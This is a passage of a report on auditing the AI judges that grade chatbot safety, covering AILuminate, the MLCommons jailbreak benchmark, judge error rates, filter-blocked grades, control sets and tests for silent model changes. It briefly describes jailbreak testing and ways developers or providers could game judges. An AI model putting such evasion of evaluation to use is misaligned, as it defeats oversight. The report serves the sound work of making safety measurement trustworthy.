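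| | OpenGuardrails | AILuminate v1.0 | MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | User can configure the policy | Public standard with 12 hazards | Numbered standard (v1.4) that covers legitimising harm and enabling it |
| Version control | User keeps the weights | Numbered releases; companies must label results from retired versions obsolete | Numbered releases |
| Accuracy | Its makers claim top-tier results in English, Chinese and multilingual tests | Designed to miss little harm; many false alarms | Judges tend to flag safe responses |
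| Access for outsiders | Model and platform are open | A tenth of the practice prompts are public and the rest available on request; official prompts and judge are secret | Method is public; attack prompts and code are withheld, but approved auditors and researchers can examine the evidence |

A panel of judges can consist entirely of downloadable models, so anyone can run it again. *When Safety Speaks a Language* took the majority verdict of three such judges.

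Ghosh and colleagues argue that AILuminate's false alarms have much less effect on its grades than on its raw scores. MLCommons bases every grade except the highest on the ratio of a system's score to that of a reference system evaluated by the same judge. A ratio of 3 or more is "Poor", and a ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good".

This helps only to a limited extent, because false alarms add to both scores instead of multiplying them. Suppose a system is unsafe 3% of the time and the reference 1% of the time. The true ratio is 3, so the system should be graded "Poor". A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would on average give them scores of 7.55% and 5.85%. The ratio falls to 1.3, and the system is graded "Good". The top grade, "Excellent", requires a score of 0.1% or less, so a perfectly safe system would probably not get that grade with this judge.

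The jailbreak benchmark's main result is the drop in a system's safe-response rate when testers add jailbreaks to the same requests. In the early version, the 39 text systems gave unsafe responses 20.1% of the time without jailbreaks and 39.9% with them, according to the judge. Goel and colleagues used the same judge for both conditions to make the comparison fair.

But the judge's error rates can't have been the same in both cases. On the human-labelled items, to which MLCommons had applied the jailbreaks, it flagged 29.7% of safe responses. If it had flagged the same share of safe responses to plain requests, the average score there would have been at least 29.7%, even if every response was safe. The actual average was 20.1%. The judge must therefore have flagged a smaller share of safe responses to plain requests, and this difference may explain some of the 19.8-point drop. MLCommons described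 the judge's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

The new group of judges hasn't removed the difficulty. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems and found that the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. However, three of the five larger systems appeared safer under attack than without it. The difference could be real, since a system may learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, but the researchers also list the judges' behaviour as a possible cause.

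### Who gains from a good score

A company that runs a hosted judge may also sell the models it grades. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and Foundry uses one of them to grade customers' assistants. The customers pay for the grading and would usually prefer a low defect rate. Microsoft therefore has two commercial reasons to want a lenient judge, although nothing in its documentation suggests that it has made one. Customers would trust the service less if they found that it was lenient, but it is hard for them to tell without seeing the guidelines.

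Moving the judge in-house can make the conflict worse, because a company that grades its own assistant can choose the judge, rubric and threshold after seeing how each affects the score. The company would be tempted to choose Candidate 2 in the earlier table, which misses 85% of harmful responses and so would make the assistant look safer. If the company means to publish the score, who chose the judge matters more than whose computer it runs on.

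An independent benchmark should do better, but independence is a matter of degree. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons used several models as judges partly because a single judge might favour its own developer's systems. Yet employees of Google and Meta, whose systems were among the first that MLCommons tested, helped write the paper, and one of the three chairs works at Google. The project's corporate sponsors could choose to have their systems included.

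This isn't evidence of favouritism, and a benchmark without any industry experts would probably be worse. But because the judge is secret, outsiders have to trust MLCommons to keep it from the companies under test. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons also consulted industry partners before deciding what to publish. Consulting them makes sense for instructions that attackers could reuse, but it could also give companies some influence over which results appear.

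One of the benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Another hoped that outside benchmarks could hold developers accountable, but worried that poor ones would give a false sense of safety. Those who worked in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. There were only five interviews, so they can't show how common these views are.

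### Grades that never arrive

A hosted judge may refuse to grade harmful text, and its provider may suspend the account that sends it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues left out proprietary models partly because harmful requests often triggered account suspensions, and the interrupted runs could have left a biased selection of results.

Missing grades are harmless on average if they are equally common among safe and unsafe responses. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes on the responses it grades, but grades only a share $g_u$ of the unsafe ones and a share $g_s$ of the safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is $\alpha$, the score among graded responses will be about

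$$\frac{\alpha g_u}{\alpha g_u + (1-\alpha) g_s}$$

This equals $\alpha$ when the two shares are the same. A content filter usually blocks a larger share of the unsafe responses than of the safe ones, so $g_u$ is smaller than $g_s$ and the score is too low.

The filter can also make a worse system look better. Suppose one assistant writes mild insults in 20 of its 200 replies. The judge grades all 200 and flags those 20, so the assistant scores 10%. A second assistant writes 40 harmful replies out of 200, but the filter blocks 30 of them because they are so severe. The judge flags the other ten among the 170 replies it grades, so the second assistant scores 5.9%, although it is harmful twice as often.

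A tester can guard against this by calculating the score twice, counting every missing grade as safe the first time and as unsafe the second. For the second assistant, this gives a range of 5% to 20%, which is too wide to support the claim that it is safer than the first. Counting every blocked reply as a failure would be correct in this case but not in others, because filters also block harmless text about sensitive subjects.

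Suspensions cause a different bias if the test runs in order of topic. If the provider suspends the account halfway through, the score may cover insults and fraud but not weapons. Sending the requests in random order makes the completed part more representative of the whole test.

A local judge doesn't depend on an account that someone can suspend, but it can still fail to grade some responses. Goel and colleagues had to replace AILuminate's original judge partly because some of its models couldn't process certain long jailbreak prompts. Maple and colleagues disclose that the newer benchmark ran 12 attacks but left one out of its results because of a limitation in the judges. Readers can therefore calculate that, if every attack has equal weight, the unsafe-response rate for all 12 could be from 17.1% to 25.4%, compared with the published 18.65% for 11.

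### Ten requirements for a shared judge

Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measurement tools so that they don't lose access to them, as is happening with Perspective. They propose five technical and five governance requirements, and name MLCommons as a model for independence, accountability and funding. The last column below compares AILuminate v1.0 with all ten requirements.

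| Requirement | What it asks | AILuminate v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric, and give each release a version that people can cite | Partly: releases have numbers, but outsiders can't identify the judge models |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Mostly: a public standard and a list of limitations |
| Context | Take account of who is speaking, who is the target and what came before | No: one request and one response |
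| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how much people agree | No: training labels come from a majority of three people |
| Languages | Test and report accuracy in every supported language | Not yet tested: English only |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from companies and from what it evaluates | Partly: a non-profit, but with industry members and a closed judge |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and labelling rules to outside audit | No: the judge and its training data are secret |
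| Legitimacy | Define harm together with the people it affects, and preserve their disagreements | Partly: an open working group, but no public comment period |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors check the tool continuously, and publish the findings and repairs | Partly: a public register of possible failures and remedies |
| Sustainability | Spread funding so that one funder's exit can't end the service | Mostly: support from several organisations |

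Hartmann and colleagues say that seven of the ten apply to any measurement tool. Of the other three, context is specific to abusive language, while uncertainty and legitimacy matter when people disagree about what the tool should measure, as they do with most safety judges. A score that reflected how much people agree would be particularly useful for office jokes, because a reply that half of readers find insulting differs from one that nobody minds. The company would still have to decide how many readers must be offended before a reply fails.

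They also say that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid. Judges such as Llama Guard let users write the definition of harm, but users tend to track their instructions no better than providers tracked their models. This is largely a matter of habit, and a team could meet the reproducibility requirement immediately by publishing its instructions and the exact model file. Establishing validity takes longer, because the team has to find out where the judge stops working.

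Transparency is harder because developers could use what is disclosed to train against the judge. The jailbreak benchmark lets approved auditors see what the public can't, which is a reasonable compromise if the people who approve the auditors have no stake in the results. MLCommons could also release each judge after replacing it. Outsiders could then check old scores, though developers might learn something about the new judge if it resembled the old one.

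Openness can also conflict with privacy. A judge that considers context needs more information about the people in a conversation, and publishing details about the labellers could expose them. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it.

Hartmann and colleagues say that no durable funding model exists, because research grants end long before maintenance stops being needed. They want three scholarly associations (the ACL, ACM and ICA) to set up a permanent working group with its own funding mechanism, and suggest that Jigsaw could help fund the transition. They don't estimate the cost.

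Labelling alone would be expensive. If three people each spent a minute on each of 400 texts in each of the 18 languages that Perspective supports, the work would take 360 hours for one kind of harm and 4,320 hours for 12, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Whoever ran the judge would have to repeat much of this work as language changed, and would also have to pay for computers and engineers.

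AI companies use the scores and could easily afford this, but relying on them would bring back the conflict of interest. Many companies could pay into a common fund without any say over the judge or the results, which would reduce the conflict but leave the fund dependent on their goodwill. Public money would be more independent, but governments also change their priorities. A mixture of company and public money seems most likely to last.

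A company can also hand over a tool it no longer wants, though the new owner still has to find the money to run it. In 2022, Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to MLCommons instead of closing it.

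## What an audit of a hosted score requires

Suppose a company tests a new version of its office assistant in June, publishes a defect rate of 8%, and hires an auditor in October. By then the provider may have changed or closed the hosted judge that produced the score, so rerunning the test may not be enough to check it. The auditor has to rely on records, many of which exist only if the company saved them during the test.

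### Five questions and their evidence

The auditor needs answers to five questions. The evidence includes a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the company has the judge rescore at intervals to detect changes.

| Question | Evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company run? | Requests, responses, raw grades, the judge's model identifier, settings, dates, failed calls | The company, though only the provider knows which model really answered |
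| What did the judge measure? | Rubric, threshold, rule for ambiguous and ungraded responses | The company, except that the provider of a sealed service keeps the rubric |
| How accurate was the judge on these responses? | Human labels for some of them, including some that the judge passed | Nobody, until the company or the auditor pays for them |
| How repeatable were the grades? | Several raw grades for each response | The company, or anyone who can still use the same judge |
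| Has the judge changed since? | Control-set grades over time, and a list of changes | The company has the grades and the provider has the list |

A reader can't determine any of these five things from the published percentage. A score of 8% could mean that the judge flagged 80 of 1,000 replies, or that it graded only 950 of them and flagged 76.

The log should include tests that the company threw away. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the company reran the test until it liked the result. Zhu and Zhang, who found that hosted judges often rank the same items differently on a second run, set a good example. On one day of their study, two copies of their program accidentally wrote to the same folder. A batch of 100 requests became 285, and 21 of the requests had conflicting results. They excluded the whole day, repeated it four days later, and reported the mistake and what it cost.

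### What hashes and metadata can prove

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file or message. Changing a single comma changes the code. If two requests have the same hash, the tester almost certainly sent the same text and settings both times. If the company publishes the hash of its complete log when it releases the score, the auditor can also confirm that nobody has edited the log since then.

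Neither check covers what happened on the provider's servers. Zhu and Zhang's repeated requests all had matching hashes, but some of the judge's rankings still changed.

The hash must also cover the message that left the tester's machine. In one follow-up experiment, a setting that should have turned off the model's reasoning never reached the server. All 100 replies hit the length limit, and none was usable. The archived hash covered the settings as the program had written them, not the message it sent, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

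Providers return some information with each reply, such as the model's name. The company should save this name for every call, because a change in it can show that an alias now points to another model. An unchanged name doesn't prove that the judge still behaves the same way, and the earlier experiments showed that an unchanged fingerprint doesn't either.

The documentation can also be wrong, and Zhu and Zhang found four cases in which a service's behaviour contradicted it. One model exceeded a supposedly hard limit on reply length 39-fold, and some requests failed because of settings that the documentation said the service would ignore. Another provider rejected a temperature of 0 and accepted only 0.6. An auditor who reads "temperature 0" in a safety report should therefore ask how the company knows the setting took effect.

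### Three levels of identity, and a checklist

Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report how precisely it can identify its judge. They define three levels:

| Level | What the tester can identify | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the model's name | How the service behaved during the test |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has fixed | The model's weights stayed the same, though its grades may still vary |
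| L2 | The hash of the weights on the tester's own server, with the software, type of hardware and settings for repeatable output | Much steadier grades, if the tester has checked this under a realistic load |

The last condition comes from their own experience with a busy local server.

Foundry's safety evaluators are at L0 at best, because customers can choose an evaluator but can't pin the model it uses. The levels also don't cover the rubric. This hardly matters to a tester who writes the rubric and saves a copy, but a sealed service could reach L1 and still give different grades if its provider rewrote the rubric. An auditor of such a service should ask for version numbers for both the rubric and the model.

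The level is the first item on a 24-item reporting checklist, which Zhu and Zhang divide into six parts.

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Identity (items 1–4) | Level, model names requested and returned, how the fingerprint behaved, and what each important setting really did |
| Measurements before the test (5–8) | How much repeated grades vary, how far apart the graded items are, and how many are too close to tell apart |
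| Pass mark (9–12) | How often good and bad judges would meet it, whether it suits the claim, and when the testers fixed it |
| Unit of measurement (13–15) | Number of runs, how to combine them, treatment of invalid replies, and changes that the testers ruled out in advance |
| Execution (16–19) | Full log, limit on requests, treatment of unreadable input, and technical success stated separately from the result |
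| Disclosure (20–24) | Excluded runs, all attempts, what is public, where each result came from, and costs |

Evaluators who can't fill in an item should mark it "unmeasured" so that readers know about the gap. Ordinary logging covers eight of the items. Items 5 to 11 need a pilot test, which Zhu and Zhang estimate would have taken about 2% of the calls in their study.

The researchers did not run a pilot first. They had made 52,988 request attempts before they ran a small test, costing about 3 yuan, which showed that none of the hosted judges tested came close to their 99% standard. They now recommend simulating a pass mark before adopting it, and keeping it only if a healthy judge would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%.

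The checklist covers repeatability much better than validity. It doesn't require human labels or a definition of harm, probably because the study's judges graded arithmetic, where a program can compute the right answer. A safety report needs both, along with the judge's error rates on the system under test.

### An audit with numbers

Suppose the company's records are complete. The judge graded all 1,000 replies and flagged 80 as demeaning. The auditor asks people to read all 80 and a random sample of 200 from the 920 that passed.

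| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 80 | 920 |
| Replies that people checked | 80 | 200 |
| Unsafe replies they found | 60 | 4 |
| Estimated unsafe replies in the whole group | 60 | 18.4 |

Four unsafe replies in 200 is 2%, and 2% of 920 is 18.4. The estimated defect rate is therefore

$$\frac{60 + 920 \times \frac{4}{200}}{1{,}000} = 7.84\%$$

The reported 8% is very close to this, but partly by luck, because the judge's 20 false alarms nearly cancelled out the about 18 demeaning replies it missed. If the auditor had checked only the flagged replies, the result would have been 6%, and the company might have concluded that its judge was too strict.

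The 18.4 is uncertain because it comes from only four replies. The usual formula gives a 95% margin of

$$1.96 \times 0.92 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{200}} \approx 1.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

either way, or a range of about 6.0% to 9.6%. But the reviewers have already found 64 unsafe replies, so the true rate for this set can't be below 6.4%. The formula works poorly with such small counts. An exact method gives about 6.5% to 10.6%, so if the company had claimed that its defect rate was below 10%, this audit wouldn't confirm it.

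Both ranges include only the uncertainty about missed harms. To estimate how the assistant behaves on all requests of this kind, the auditor also has to allow for the choice of these 1,000 requests, which raises the margin from 1.8 to about 2.3 points.

The same labels provide a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy. It caught 60 of an estimated 78.4 demeaning replies, or 77%, with a range of 56% to 92% by the exact method.

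Each of the four unsafe replies in the sample represents 4.6 replies overall, so changing one label moves the estimate by almost half a point. A second person should check these four labels with particular care, along with any close calls among the other 196. The reviewers should see flagged and passed replies in random order, without the judge's verdicts, which could influence them. They also need the company's definition of "demeaning", or the audit will mix up the judge's mistakes with disagreements about what the word means.

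The auditor must choose the 200 replies, because the company could otherwise pick harmless ones. The company can first number the replies and give the auditor a hash of the complete file. The auditor then picks 200 of the passed replies by drawing their numbers at random, and the company can't replace an embarrassing reply without changing the hash.

### Altering responses to test the judge

Human labels can be used to count a judge's mistakes on one set of responses, but they don't show what would change its grades. Dev and colleagues built the Judge Reliability Harness to test this and released it as free software in February 2026. The program alters a set of responses in controlled ways and checks how a judge grades the new versions.

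The program makes some changes that should reverse the verdict, rewriting a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric, or so that the correct label changes, while keeping the topic and structure. It also makes changes that should not affect the verdict, such as adding blank lines or indentation, paraphrasing the response, or making it longer or shorter with the same content. The program also sends exact copies, writes new examples for each level of a severity scale, and edits records of AI agents at work to add or remove violations.

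Language models write the altered versions, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. This human review mattered most for the agent records. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records into which GPT-4o was supposed to insert a violation, mainly because its safety training interfered.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS (which covers threats to national security and public safety), and on PERSUADE, a set of school essays marked from 1 to 6. The table gives each judge's average share of correct grades across the tests.

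| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 61% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% |

Llama did best on both safety benchmarks and was by far the cheapest. On a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, which used the agent records, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations and Gemini wrongly flagged four of the 16 records that should have passed. GPT-4o and Llama each missed two violations and wrongly flagged one record.

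The paper concludes that changes in layout generally disrupt judges more than changes in wording. On HarmBench, the judges were right about 50% to 62% of the time after layout changes and 72% after paraphrasing. But they were right only 68% of the time on exact copies, so layout can account for only part of the errors. On FORTRESS, the pattern was the opposite, and the judges were right 73% to 83% of the time after layout changes and 58% after paraphrasing. More worryingly, when FORTRESS responses were rewritten to reverse the correct verdict, the judges gave the new verdict only half the time.

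These percentages are rough, and Dev and colleagues call the results preliminary. They used only about 10 to 16 original items from each benchmark, so one item can move a judge's result on a single test by six to ten percentage points. This is too little evidence to rank the judges, but an auditor can still use the method by altering the company's own replies, without seeing inside the judge. For example, the auditor could put Tom's toaster note into bullet points and check whether it still passes.

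### Keeping a control set

Altered replies test the judge available in October, which may not be the judge that graded the replies in June. To relate the October results to the June scores, the company needs a control set that it started using before the test.

A reasonable control set for the office assistant might contain 200 saved replies with the requests that prompted them. Half should be clear cases, some safe and some unsafe, covering every kind of harm, length and language in the real test. The other half should be close to the threshold, like the toaster note, because a small change in the judge will affect these first. People should label all 200 once, and the company should keep the set private so that a developer can't train the assistant on it.

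The judge's verdicts on borderline replies also vary at random, so the company has to measure this variation before it can recognise a real change. It could run the set 20 times, spread over two weeks and different times of day. The first ten runs establish the judge's usual verdict on each reply, and the other ten show how many replies get a different verdict in an ordinary run. Using the same ten runs for both would make the judge look more consistent than it is.

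Suppose that an average of eight replies per run receive a different verdict from their usual one, with a standard deviation of two. The company could trigger an alert whenever the count is more than three standard deviations above average, which here means above 14. Counting changed verdicts works better than tracking the total number of failures, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

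If the counts follow a bell curve, weekly checks would produce a false alarm about once every two years. Most of this risk comes from estimating the standard deviation from only ten runs. If the company knew the standard deviation exactly, false alarms would come about once every 14 years.

A change that reversed the usual verdict on another 12 replies would almost always trigger the alarm. A change that reversed it on only another four would trigger the alarm in about 16% of weeks, which gives an 82% chance of at least one alarm in ten weeks. The clear cases need a separate rule, because their verdicts should hardly ever change at random. If one of them gets the wrong verdict three runs in a row, someone should investigate.

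The company should also run the control set right before and after each test whose score it plans to publish. If both runs look normal, the judge probably didn't change much during the test. The October auditor can then compare the June runs with a new one.

After an alarm, the company could take these steps:

1. Run the control set five more times that day to rule out a fluke.
2. Check its own side for a new software version, a changed setting or stored grades that hide the judge's current behaviour.
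3. Read the replies whose verdicts changed and note whether the judge has become stricter, more lenient or just different.
4. Regrade the replies from the last published test before comparing any new score with the old one.
5. Ask the provider what changed, and mark the break in the published series whether or not the provider answers.

Even a well-run control set can't reveal a change on a subject that its texts don't cover.

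### Is it still the same model?

Statisticians have developed more general tests of whether a service still runs the same model. These tests compare two batches of output to check whether they differ by more than chance would produce. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change when one has occurred.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare batches of text. The auditor sends 25 prompts about ten times each to the service and to a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. The test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and then calculates

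$$\text{distance} = \text{matches within batch A} + \text{matches within batch B} - 2 \times \text{matches between A and B}$$

using the average number of matches in each case. If replies from the same batch match at 20 positions on average, and replies from different batches match at 16, the distance is 20 + 20 − 32 = 8. To find out whether 8 is unusually large, a program shuffles the replies between the batches many times and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two batches came from different distributions.

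In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save money. In summer 2024, the test showed that 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models differed from the versions Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same test much weaker on some smaller quantized models, with power below 20% and often close to its 5% false-alarm rate. They also trained classifiers to recognise quantized models from their writing, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself doesn't work well either, because models can rarely give their exact version and a provider can instruct them to give another name.

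Probabilities contain more information than text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithm of the probability they gave to each likely first token. These numbers vary a little from one request to the next, so the method compares averages:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

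Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two batches, and $n$ is the number of tokens. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single extra step of training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. Because they couldn't confirm what had happened, they set a strict rule and reported a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. None were in the 19 models they accessed through OpenAI. One was in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure. GPT-4o is Foundry's judge model, but there is no evidence that Foundry's evaluators used the affected copy.

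Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which may have made no practical difference.

Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities, so some of the same researchers developed a method that needs only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, even a tiny change in the model can then make it choose the same one every time. Borderline replies in a control set are useful for the same reason.

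To find such prompts, the method sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference, then later samples them again to check whether the mix of answers has changed. Several prompts are better than one because, with a single prompt and two equally likely answers, three new samples will all match 25% of the time by chance, which could look like a change. With ten samples, that happens only 0.2% of the time.

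The researchers monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 services they searched. The method fails when a service hides the start of the model's output, and it would be difficult to use on newer models that don't let users set the temperature.

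Other tests need a local copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares replies from the service with many replies from the local copy. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes this kind of check, which tests whether the replies fit the right overall pattern, from checks in which the service and the local copy use the same random seed. Either kind could help a company that runs a downloadable judge on someone else's servers, but not a company that uses a closed model such as GPT-4o.

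Identity tests are even harder to run on a sealed service. Foundry's customers can't send its judge the letter "x" and read the first token, because they receive only a grade and a short reason. They could use Gao and colleagues' test to compare batches of those reasons, which would reveal some changes in the guidelines as well as the model. But an auditor mainly wants to know whether the grades have changed, and a control set measures that directly. An identity test can flag a hardware change that doesn't affect the grades, and it can miss a rubric change if it tests only the model.

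All these methods work better against accidental or undisclosed changes than against deliberate cheating. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise an auditor's prompts and send them to the right model while everyone else gets a cheaper one. Mixing control texts with ordinary requests makes them harder to recognise, but a provider could still do it, particularly if the auditor sends the same 200 texts every week.

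### What outsiders can check, and what they need from others

An auditor can do useful work with very little access, and each additional kind of access answers more questions.

| What the auditor has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Requests and responses | Have people label a random sample and estimate the true defect rate |
| Raw grades as well | Measure the judge's errors and get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels |
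| A working connection to the judge | Measure repeatability, alter responses, and compare current grades with saved ones |
| The provider's cooperation | Find out which model and guidelines produced the grades, when they changed, and why some calls failed |

Access to the raw grades gives an auditor a smaller margin for the same number of replies read by people. In the worked audit, people read 280 replies and the missed harms added a margin of 1.8 points. If the auditor had only the replies and people labelled a random 280 of the 1,000, the margin would be about 3.2 points.

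Even with all the replies and grades, outsiders have to rely on the provider to say which model was running in June. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted hardware as a solution. A protected part of the chip can sign a statement of which software it loaded, so customers don't need the provider's description, but the provider has to install suitable machines and offer the service. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer also exist, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one method takes several minutes per proof for a fairly small model.

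There are good reasons to limit who sees the material: it may contain private information, help attackers or let developers train against the rubric. But these reasons don't justify refusing an audit. An auditor can read private replies on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the counts. Removing names is sometimes enough to protect privacy, although the auditor should check that removing them doesn't change the grades.

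Zhu and Zhang release their material in a way that companies could copy. They publish their derived data, settings, reports and costs, but keep the raw replies private and offer them on request, subject to the providers' terms of service. They also publish a hash of every private file, so anyone who later gets access can confirm that the files are the ones behind the published results.

A provider could do something similar for a secret rubric by returning a hash of the current guidelines with every grade. The hash would change whenever the provider edited the guidelines, without revealing their content, so the October auditor would know whether to ask what had changed. Customers would still have to trust that the judge used those guidelines, and the hash wouldn't show whether an edit corrected a spelling mistake or introduced a new definition of harm.
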